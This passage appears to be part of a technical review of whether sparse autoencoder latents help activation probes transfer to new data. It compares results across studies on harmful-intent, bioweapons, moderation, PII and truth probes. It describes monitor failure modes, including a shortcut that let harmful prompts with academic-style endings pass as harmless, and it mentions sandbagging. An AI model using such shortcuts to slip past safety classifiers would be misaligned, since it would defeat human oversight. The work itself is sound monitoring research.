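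gain = test AUROC of the pick from the larger pool − test AUROC of the pick from the original pool

The gain from adding latent-based probes can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, while a latent-based probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. Someone choosing a monitor doesn't have the test scores, so they would pick the latent-based probe for its higher validation score, which lowers the test score by 0.02. Comparing the best test score from each pool would miss this loss, because adding a probe to a pool can't lower its best test score.

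With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since a helpful restriction adds little when clean data is plentiful. They then made training harder in three ways, by cutting the number of examples to as few as two, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the procedure picked latent-based probes on as many as 40 datasets. Some of those picks came from ties, because many methods score perfectly on validation data when there are very few examples, and the rule broke ties in favour of latents.

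The label-noise test needed a different method because flipped labels make validation scores unreliable too. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single probe on 128 latents, and logistic regression did better on average.

An early version of this work reached the opposite conclusion. In a blog post originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested probes on more than 60 datasets. Latent-based probes beat the alternatives in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. They also seemed to tolerate wrong labels better. In a later post, Kantamneni and Engels explain that once they chose methods by validation score, they could no longer predict when latent-based probes would do better on noisy data.

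When Kantamneni and colleagues let probes read the whole text, much of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoder latents came from pooling across tokens. On 60 of the datasets, they took each latent's highest value over all tokens and trained a probe on the result. This probe beat the last-token methods on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for latents from the last token alone, but it used every token and the methods it beat did not. Adding a probe on raw activations that learns how much weight to give each token reduced the latents' share of wins to 8.7%.

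None of these tests measures transfer, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training data. The results are evidence against the idea that sparse probes overfit less. The evidence on shortcuts comes from a much smaller part of the study.

### Eight tests with shifted data

For eight of the 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples from a changed version. Three tasks ask whether a text contains a particular phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"), and for these they translated the test texts. Three ask whether a historical figure is male, American or a politician, and for these they changed how the names were written or used cartoon characters instead. For the last two, on grammaticality and on whether one text follows from another, they used harder versions that other researchers had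 built.

Validation data from the original source couldn't guide the choice of method, so the researchers compared logistic regression on raw activations with one latent-based probe. The raw-activation probe did better overall. The blog post, which used a larger autoencoder and 100 latents, breaks the result down by type of shift. The difference between the two kinds of probe was within the margin of error on most tasks. The exception was the translated texts, where the latent-based probes did much worse.

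For example, in the "living room" task, the latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had a test AUROC of 0.99 on the original English examples but 0.64 on the French test set. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Similarly, a latent that perfectly detected "control group" in English did not activate on the Spanish, German and French translations.

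This latent responds to text about living rooms, but only in English, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. The English training data could not have revealed this limit. The blog post attributes it to the autoencoders' training data, which was mainly English. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from a collection of text, so a probe built on its latents can inherit gaps in that text as well as in the probe's own labelled examples. The gains that Smith and colleagues got from fine-tuning on chat are consistent with this explanation.

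Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts explained the poor transfer. They chose three of the shifted tasks on which latents did badly and, for each, took the eight latents that differed most between classes. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put likely shortcuts last. If the lowest-ranked latents were shortcuts, dropping them should have improved transfer. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the task about whether one text follows from another. Dropping latents did not help on the politician task, and they infer that the probe needed all eight.

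The two gains were small next to the fall in AUROC between the original and shifted data, so they conclude that shortcuts weren't the main problem and that the latents didn't carry over. The model's ranking was rough, though. On the "living room" task, it put a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.648 against 0.640 for the living-room latent. With 300 test examples, that difference is too small to mean anything. More importantly, all eight scored between 0.45 and 0.65, so there was no good latent to pick.

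Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 throughout because the methods on raw activations did best there, a choice that probably favoured those methods. A commenter on the later blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, objected that a concept might have a clean latent at some other layer. A dense probe at layer 20 could still detect the concept by combining many weakly related features, while a probe limited to a few latents could not. The commenter suggested letting every method choose among several layers. Someone replied that they agreed in principle but doubted it would change much.

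Newer autoencoders haven't improved results much on these datasets either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested a new design on the same benchmark, using two smaller models. The gains over existing autoencoders were marginal, although the design clearly beat them on a different benchmark.

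### Whether a question has an answer

In both of these studies, the dense probe usually transferred well enough to be hard to beat. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a question can be answered from the information given, a concept on which the dense probe often transferred poorly. They used 2,000 training examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. In half of the examples, the passage doesn't answer the question. The model was again an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and the autoencoders were again from Gemma Scope, at layers 20 and 31.

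They tested transfer on four other datasets. IDK has questions in the same style as SQuAD. BoolQ has passages with yes-or-no questions. The third gives values for some variables and asks for the result of a calculation, which is unanswerable if it includes a variable with no value. The fourth asks whether the model knows the age of either a popular actor or someone with a randomly generated name.

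On held-out SQuAD examples at layer 31, the dense probe was about 90% accurate and the best single latent about 80%. Neither was consistently accurate on the other datasets. The dense probe and several latents did well on the calculations. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on IDK, and results on BoolQ were poor. On the questions about actors, the dense probe did badly, but a few of the latents chosen on SQuAD did well. This is the clearest case in the three studies of a latent transferring where a dense probe failed. At layer 20, transfer was generally worse, and nearly all the probes and latents failed on the questions about actors.

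When Heindrich and colleagues trained the dense probe on ten different random samples of SQuAD, its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, even though the ten directions were very similar. They attribute the variation to minor differences in the training data. Since they report accuracy and not AUROC, some of it could also come from shifts in the scores. Rewording the prompt template in five ways made little difference to either kind of probe, so small changes of format don't explain the dense probe's failures.

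In their main results, Heindrich and colleagues read each latent before the step that sets most latents to zero. At that point a latent is a row of the encoder matrix multiplied by the activation, plus an offset, which makes it a linear probe on the raw activation. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of linear probe that differ only in where their directions come from. Logistic regression fits a direction to the labels, while this method picks one from 131,000 that the autoencoder learned without labels. When they read the latents after the zeroing step, fewer were useful, but the overall conclusion was the same.

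When Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately, they found some with over 80% accuracy for every dataset, including those where the latents chosen on SQuAD had failed. The dictionary contained good latents, but selecting them with labelled SQuAD examples missed them. At layer 31, the three latents that did best on SQuAD also transferred better than the rest. In their other experiments, only the top latent did. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on other datasets.

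These per-dataset latents are weaker evidence for a general notion of answerability than they seem. A latent that responds to famous actors would separate the questions about ages well, even though it has nothing to do with answerability, and Heindrich and colleagues suspect that latents of this sort are involved. With so many latents to choose from, one can also be accurate by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose core parts keep their random starting values throughout training. The best single latent from the partly random autoencoders was about as accurate as the best one from the fully trained ones. So an accurate latent on one dataset doesn't show that the autoencoder has learned the concept, and the latent may well fail on another dataset.

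Heindrich and colleagues then replaced the 2,000 SQuAD training examples with 2,000 from BoolQ, keeping the task the same. Both latents and dense probes could become considerably worse on the other datasets. They point to how BoolQ's creators made its unanswerable questions, by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example. This produces only one kind of unanswerable question, so a probe can succeed by checking whether the passage and the question belong together.

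### How far the evidence reaches

Across the three studies, limiting a probe to a few latents did not reliably improve transfer. It lowered accuracy or made no difference on familiar data, and usually lowered accuracy on new data too, with the questions about actors as the main exception. These results give no good reason to expect that using latents will keep a monitor accurate on data from a new source when its labelled examples all come from one source.

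The evidence on transfer is narrow. The three studies cover over a hundred datasets, but only about a dozen comparisons test transfer: the DeepMind test set, eight shifted tasks and the four other answerability datasets. All of these use Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, but not the tests on shifted data. Two of the studies also share authors, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. Fomin tested other models, with mixed results, but used probes on all the latents, which is a different comparison.

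People who accept the results still disagree about what failed. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in an exchange with Nanda that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how good the autoencoder is. He thought the case for expecting better generalisation had been fairly weak from the start. Even if the latents were a perfect and complete list of the concepts a model uses, he wrote, sparse probes might not transfer much better than dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

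Nanda replied that an autoencoder should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with latents that performed nearly as well as the dense probe. A clear gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoders weren't good enough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least for new combinations of concepts, and attribute the failure to dictionaries whose directions are substantially wrong.

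For someone choosing a probe today, Nanda's point matters more, because the perfect autoencoder in Marks's argument doesn't exist. But Marks also described a version of the experiment he would consider fair. A person would read what each latent responds to and decide which ones the probe may use, instead of letting the training labels select them. That would add knowledge missing from the training data, such as the fact that question marks have nothing to do with harm. The closest test in these studies had a language model rank eight latents by their descriptions, and it covered three tasks.

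## Where have sparse features helped, and why do the results differ?

Four teams report that latents beat raw activations in at least one comparison, and for three of them the gain was on out-of-distribution data. But latents can win because their probe pools over more tokens, as was often the case for Kantamneni and colleagues, so it matters whether the probe on raw activations had an equally good way to combine tokens.

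### Bioweapons prompts

An early result in favour of sparse features came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". The activations came from a small 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the autoencoders were trained on text with extra biology.

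With maximum pooling, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the "human" set, raw activations did slightly better on Sonnet. Latents had their largest advantage on a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Their AUROC on that set was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

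Bricken and colleagues also pooled the raw activations, by taking the highest value of each entry over all tokens, but this can produce a vector unlike that of any token in the text. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3) and the probe's direction is (1, 1), both tokens score 0, but the entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6. This problem affects latents less, because each one is zero on most tokens and its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere. Maximum pooling helped raw activations on Anthropic's synthetic prompts, but Kantamneni and colleagues found it worked poorly on theirs.

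A dense probe can instead learn which tokens to attend to. The one that cut the latents' share of wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests has two lists of weights, q and v:

score = Σ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, q determines each token's weight, and v determines its score. Bricken and colleagues suggested such pooling but did not try it, so their 0.96 against 0.90 doesn't show that latents would beat a well-pooled dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to Anthropic's data.

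### Moderation at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o, using probes for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Probes on maximum-pooled latents generally beat a dense probe on the last token when the test data came from the same sources as the training data. Film reviews were an exception when there were few training examples, perhaps because the last token already holds most of the information about sentiment.

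For harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing also tested transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. At equal in-distribution AUROC, the latents did worse on the new data than the dense probe in two of these four cases. The latents were weakest at transfer from English, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The two studies differ in model, autoencoder, task and baseline, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

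Prompted probing transferred better. It adds a question to the end of the passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains a dense probe on the final token of the new prompt. This probe matched or beat the ordinary dense probe in all four cases and needed the least training data. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information into the last token, while maximum pooling gathers it from outside the model. Combining the two methods gave little extra benefit, as one would expect if they serve the same purpose. Prompted probing takes more compute, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

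They also tried pooling the dense probe's activations by taking the maximum of each raw entry, and by averaging after scaling the activations to equal length. Both lowered performance. They did not try a learned weighting, so their in-distribution result for latents has the same limitation as Anthropic's.

### Personal data in customer messages

The most striking result for latents comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire's own report on a product it helped to deploy. The product detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The training messages were all synthetic, to protect customers' privacy. The test data included real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

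The probes classified each token separately, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On real messages, the latent-based probe found more of the personal data than any other probe, and it lost less accuracy between synthetic and real text. Goodfire also trained attention probes on raw activations and on latents, but even after extensive tuning, these transferred less well. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, matched the latent-based probe at finding complete items and scored higher on a looser measure that accepts partial matches.

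The choice of classifier may explain some of the gap. In its main comparison, Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and boosted decision trees on the raw activations. Trees split on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw activations, whose entries each respond to several things. Bricken and colleagues also found that a decision tree did better on latents than on raw activations, although both trees did worse than logistic regression. This can't be the whole explanation, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression, and attention probes don't split on single entries.

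Language may matter more. On synthetic test data, latents did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting but not in English, though this isn't a clean comparison because the tests used different autoencoders for different languages. But the autoencoder behind the main results was trained partly on Japanese text, whereas the "living room" latent that failed on French came from one trained mainly on English. Goodfire also points out that its autoencoder had only eight latents for each entry of the activation, while most earlier work used 32. An autoencoder with more latents may split a concept among more of them, and a small training set may not be enough to find them all.

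### Image classifiers

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses a single activation vector for each image, so pooling isn't an issue. The researchers trained autoencoders on the outputs of three image models, using ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained linear classifiers on either the original outputs or all the latents, and tested them on four other collections with ImageNet's categories. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original outputs, then on the latents.

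| Image model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The table only partly supports Olson and colleagues' conclusion that latents improve out-of-distribution generalisation. Latents were better in five of the twelve comparisons. Even for DINOv2, where they were better in three out of four, they did so much worse on art that the average fell from 67.6% to 66.7%. The baseline might also improve with more tuning, which the team didn't have the resources to do.

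The gains seem to depend on sparsity. When Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders without the penalty that keeps most latents inactive, the results were similar to those on the original outputs. The autoencoder and the classifier also learned from the same ImageNet photographs. This may have made ImageNet's categories easier to separate without making the classifier better at art.

### Information lost in reconstruction

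Sparse features may have done poorly elsewhere because the autoencoder loses information the probe needs. In the DeepMind experiment on harmful intent, a dense probe transferred worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Bricken and colleagues tried to restore the lost information. They trained a classifier on the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, then gave its prediction to the latent-based classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap in the cases where latents had performed worse than raw activations.

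However, a classifier that used only the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct did about as well as one that used the latents or the full activation. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's penalty on active latents makes their values too small, which leaves a little of every feature in the unreconstructed part. Finding a concept there therefore doesn't prove that it is missing from the latents.

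The usual measure of reconstruction can also hide large losses. In many models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that rebuilds this direction well gets an excellent score, whatever it does with the rest. If the direction has a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

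unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w₁)

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan estimated each latent's importance by how much removing it harmed the language model. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, because many different sets of latents can rebuild the same dominant direction.

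Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%, but it hardly changed the accuracy of sparse probes. With probes trained on 20 latents for four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every model, and changes on single tasks ranged from a 2.44-point loss to a 3.13-point gain. They did not test transfer. But massive activations probably don't explain the disappointing results with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, because the distortion in those autoencoders was very small and Gemma 2 had the least dominant directions of the models they studied.

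### Concepts that are split or missing

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still divide a concept in an unhelpful way. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) focuses on feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. For instance, a latent for words starting with S may stop responding to short ones because another latent covers them. This lets the autoencoder use one latent where it would otherwise need two. Absorption could hurt a probe if a latent for weapons didn't respond to pipe bombs because they had their own latent. Without pipe bombs in its training data, the probe would have no reason to use the pipe-bomb latent.

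Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by replacing a random 30% of tokens with an ellipsis while collecting activations for the autoencoder, which breaks up words that usually occur together. On the eight shifted tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, average AUROC rose by 1.48% on Pythia-160M and 2.4% on Gemma-2-2B. Absorption may therefore be part of the problem, but dense probes on raw activations still did better on both models.

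A concept may also be missing because it was rare in the autoencoder's training text. An experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, tested this with two autoencoders of the same size. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on the same number of tokens from a million real conversations with chatbots. The experiment compared how well each could rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

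The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat autoencoder. The chat autoencoder's top latent responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the web-text autoencoder's top three responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. An autoencoder trained on conversations with the base model's activations (before chat training) rebuilt the direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations.

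This experiment covered one small model and trained one autoencoder per condition. It also tested how well latents reconstruct a direction, not how well a probe transfers. In the DeepMind study, fine-tuning on conversations had not closed the gap, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. In Bricken and colleagues' study, extra biology text helped on every test set except the "human" one. Training an autoencoder on suitable text is worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably make latents better than raw activations.

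### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues offer an explanation in which dense probes also have a weakness. They assume that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, h = Wz, where each column of W is one concept's direction and the matching entry of z is that concept's strength. If there are more concepts than entries in h, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A linear probe can then fail even though the model represents every concept linearly.

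Suppose an activation has only two entries but represents three concepts, each either absent or present at strength 1. Harm has the direction (0.7, 0.7), chemistry (1, 0) and urgency (0, 1). A probe for harm adds the two entries and flags any message whose total is above 1.2. It classifies every message with at most one concept correctly, since harm alone scores 1.4 and chemistry or urgency alone scores 1. But an urgent, harmless chemistry question has the activation (1, 1) and scores 2, so the probe flags it.

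No other linear probe can solve this. The activation for harm alone lies on the line between the empty message at (0, 0) and the harmless question at (1, 1), and a linear score that is below the threshold at both ends is below it everywhere in between. A method that is given the three directions can still tell the messages apart by finding which concepts' directions add up to the activation.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but they may also have to represent far more concepts. Ignoring constant factors, recovering k active concepts out of n takes about k log(n/k) entries with a nonlinear method and about (k²/log k) log(n/k) with a linear one. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the nonlinear method needs about 920 entries and the linear one about 20,000. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, which falls between the two. These figures are for recovering every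 concept, though, and a probe needs only one, so a particular probe may still work. For example, the DeepMind dense probe handled new jailbreaks almost perfectly.

To test the theory, Barin-Pacela and colleagues made artificial activations from known concepts and held back certain combinations for testing. For each activation, they ran an iterative search for the sparse set of concepts that best explained it. Given the true concept directions, the search reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations, with from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions from data, it still beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but did worse than the probe with more. Autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

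An autoencoder could fail here because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder, which computes the latents in one step, picks the wrong ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting explanations. Their updated full paper attributes the failure mainly to the dictionary, since replacing the encoder with the iterative search made little difference. Their abstract in the conference proceedings attributes it to the encoder, and states that the search substantially improves results even with an autoencoder's dictionary. Both explanations are consistent with the result that the true directions and a search for each input would solve the problem.

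The evidence from real models is much weaker. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 95.8% for the iterative search with learned directions, 95.6% for the dense probe on raw activations and 94.6% for autoencoder latents. The theory predicts this order, but the search beat the dense probe by only 0.2 percentage points, and the test data came from the same sources as the training data.

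### Finding shortcuts and removing them

Latents have been more useful for finding out what a probe has learned. Bricken and colleagues found that their bioweapons classifier used a latent for academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words and italic headers, as a sign of harmlessness. They added three endings in this style, separately, to each of 300 harmful prompts. The classifiers rated almost all 900 results as harmless, including the classifier on raw activations, which had evidently learned the same shortcut. Endings based on the most heavily weighted entries in the raw activations, mostly polite thanks, worked far less well.

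But individual raw entries are a weak baseline for this. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one. They ran a trained dense probe over a large body of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The top latents included one for full stops and other punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A dense probe run over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile also responded most strongly to punctuation.

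They found something similar in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,000, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression on raw activations could also find such errors, but the single latent classified the mislabelled sentences correctly considerably more often, perhaps because the autoencoder never saw the faulty labels. Another practical advantage of latents is that they show several shortcuts separately, whereas a dense probe blends them into one direction.

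Once someone has found a shortcut, they can stop the probe from using it. Marks considers this a fairer test of latents than limiting how many the probe can use. His preferred example is a classifier of people's biographies that had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues removed the latents related to gender without needing data labelled for gender. Bricken and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by removing the formatting latent and retraining, but it didn't help. The classifier got worse on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the "human" one.

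Nanda told Marks that poor transfer was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in autoencoders. He also cited failures in other applications, a growing list of known defects such as absorption and missing concepts, and the few successes, which seemed narrow. Marks agreed that the defects count against autoencoders. But when an ordinary method outperforms them, he takes it mainly as a sign that the task didn't need interpretability, and he counts a dense probe as an ordinary method if nobody examines its direction.

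Marks thinks removing latents is most promising when nobody can collect data that separates the shortcut from the intended concept. Deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies, so they were not such a difficult case. He said this made him less confident that removing latents would work on harder problems, though he still thought the argument was sound. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be impossible to collect in practice if people put as much effort into creating it as they put into interpretability.

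## Does training on more kinds of data make a probe transfer better?

Training a probe on varied data can weaken its reliance on shortcuts that nobody has noticed. If each dataset has its own shortcut but all of them share the same signal, the signal predicts the label well across the combined data, but no single shortcut does. Removing a latent that carries a shortcut, by contrast, requires someone to notice the shortcut first.

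The two-feature example showed this with one shortcut and its exact reversal, but with enough datasets the shortcuts only need to differ. Suppose every dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the difference between the class averages in dataset i is s + cᵢ, where s is the shared signal and cᵢ is that dataset's shortcut. A difference-of-means probe trained on m such datasets of equal size has the direction

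w = s + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)/m

If the shortcuts are equally strong and at right angles to each other and to the signal s, the average of m shortcuts is 1/√m times as long as one of them. If each shortcut is twice as long as the signal, a probe trained on one dataset points 63° away from the signal, however many examples that dataset has. The angle falls to 45° with four datasets and 27° with 16.

Averaging over datasets doesn't remove a shortcut that they all share. If the harmful prompts are shorter than the harmless ones in all 16 datasets, the probe will still use length. *Invariant risk minimisation*, a training method that tries to make a model rely only on relationships that hold in every dataset, has the same weakness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests the method on text classifiers, states that it works only if the shortcuts vary between training sets while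 the true relationship stays fixed.

For a probe to transfer, the training and test data must also share a signal it can use. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUROC was only 0.606. It rose to 0.832 when they restricted the probe to about 14 principal components of the role-play activations, still fitting its weights only on role-play data. They needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, so 0.832 is not a fair estimate of transfer. It does mean that the role-play data contained a signal that carries over to sandbagging, but that training on the role-play labels alone did not isolate it.

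### Negated statements

The clearest example of the mechanism comes from early work on truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained their 2023 classifier only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then showed that probes transferred much better when trained on both kinds of statement, but the reason was unclear.

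Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, made a negated version of each, and took activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They approximated each activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones, so a probe that relies only on t_P to classify affirmative statements will get negated ones backwards.

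A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. On negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P, so how well the probe separates them depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe is no better than guessing. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true statements as false. When the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out and t_G remains.

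When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to the training data, the probe also became better at separating true from false in sentences joined by "and" or "or", which it hadn't seen. Adding those joined sentences to the training data as well improved the probe only marginally, presumably because the negated statements had already removed the main shortcut.

They also found smaller shortcuts. After they removed both t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did so using information specific to that topic. They therefore trained on equal numbers of statements from each training topic. Logistic regression was then 94.5% accurate on a topic it hadn't seen, but only 70.2% accurate on the joined sentences. They note that different types of statement need different thresholds, which may explain some of those errors.

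Later work suggests that a probe can transfer to negated statements without training on them if it is applied at a suitable layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, the reversal the formula predicts when t_P is longer. At layer 12, the two directions explained about a third each. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements transferred well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements also depends more on the language model than on the probe.

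### Forty-one datasets of right and wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression probe was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on the same eight datasets.

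They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, paraphrase detection and arithmetic. They kept the eight datasets from three tasks (short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion) for testing. For training, they used up to 800 examples from each of the other 41 datasets, which covered the remaining 14 tasks.

Every dataset contained both correct and incorrect answers, so knowing which dataset an example came from did not reveal its label, unlike in Fomin's collection, where it usually did. For multiple-choice questions, the incorrect answers were the wrong options, and for most other questions, GPT-4 wrote a convincing false answer.

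Liu and colleagues trained their probes on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, rather than on the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of these heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. They first trained a preliminary probe on each head's output at the last token, using all the training datasets together. For each dataset, they picked the one or two heads whose probes did best on 100 validation examples. The final probe took the joined outputs of all the chosen heads as input.

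The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, in per cent. The first column of results is the best measure of transfer, because the training data for it had no examples of the task being tested.

| Method | Trained on other tasks | Plus other datasets for the same task | Plus the test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
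| Whole model fine-tuned | 77.7 | 76.1 | 85.2 |
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

Logistic regression improved by almost 15 percentage points over the TruthfulQA probe on the same eight datasets. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, and accuracy generally rose. The number of examples also rose, but that doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since probes trained on only 10 examples per dataset, or about 410 in total, did about as well as those trained on 800 per dataset. However, the procedure apparently still used 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose heads, so it used far more than 410 labels overall.

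In tests with 4, 8 and 12 training datasets, probes on attention heads were at least three points more accurate than probes on the residual stream. The comparison gave the attention-head probes a slight advantage, because they could combine many more locations in the model.

Neither overlap between the training and test data nor GPT-4's writing style seems to have inflated the 70% average much. The training tasks included versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with the short answers rewritten as full sentences. Without those two test datasets, though, the averages would be slightly higher, at 69.8% for logistic regression and 72.2% for difference of means. GPT-4 also wrote the false answers in several training datasets and in four of the test datasets, so the probes could have learned to recognise its style. Pooling datasets doesn't remove a shortcut that they share.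 But on the four test datasets with false answers from other sources, the two probes averaged 68.5% and 71.5%, about the same as on the four with GPT-4's answers.

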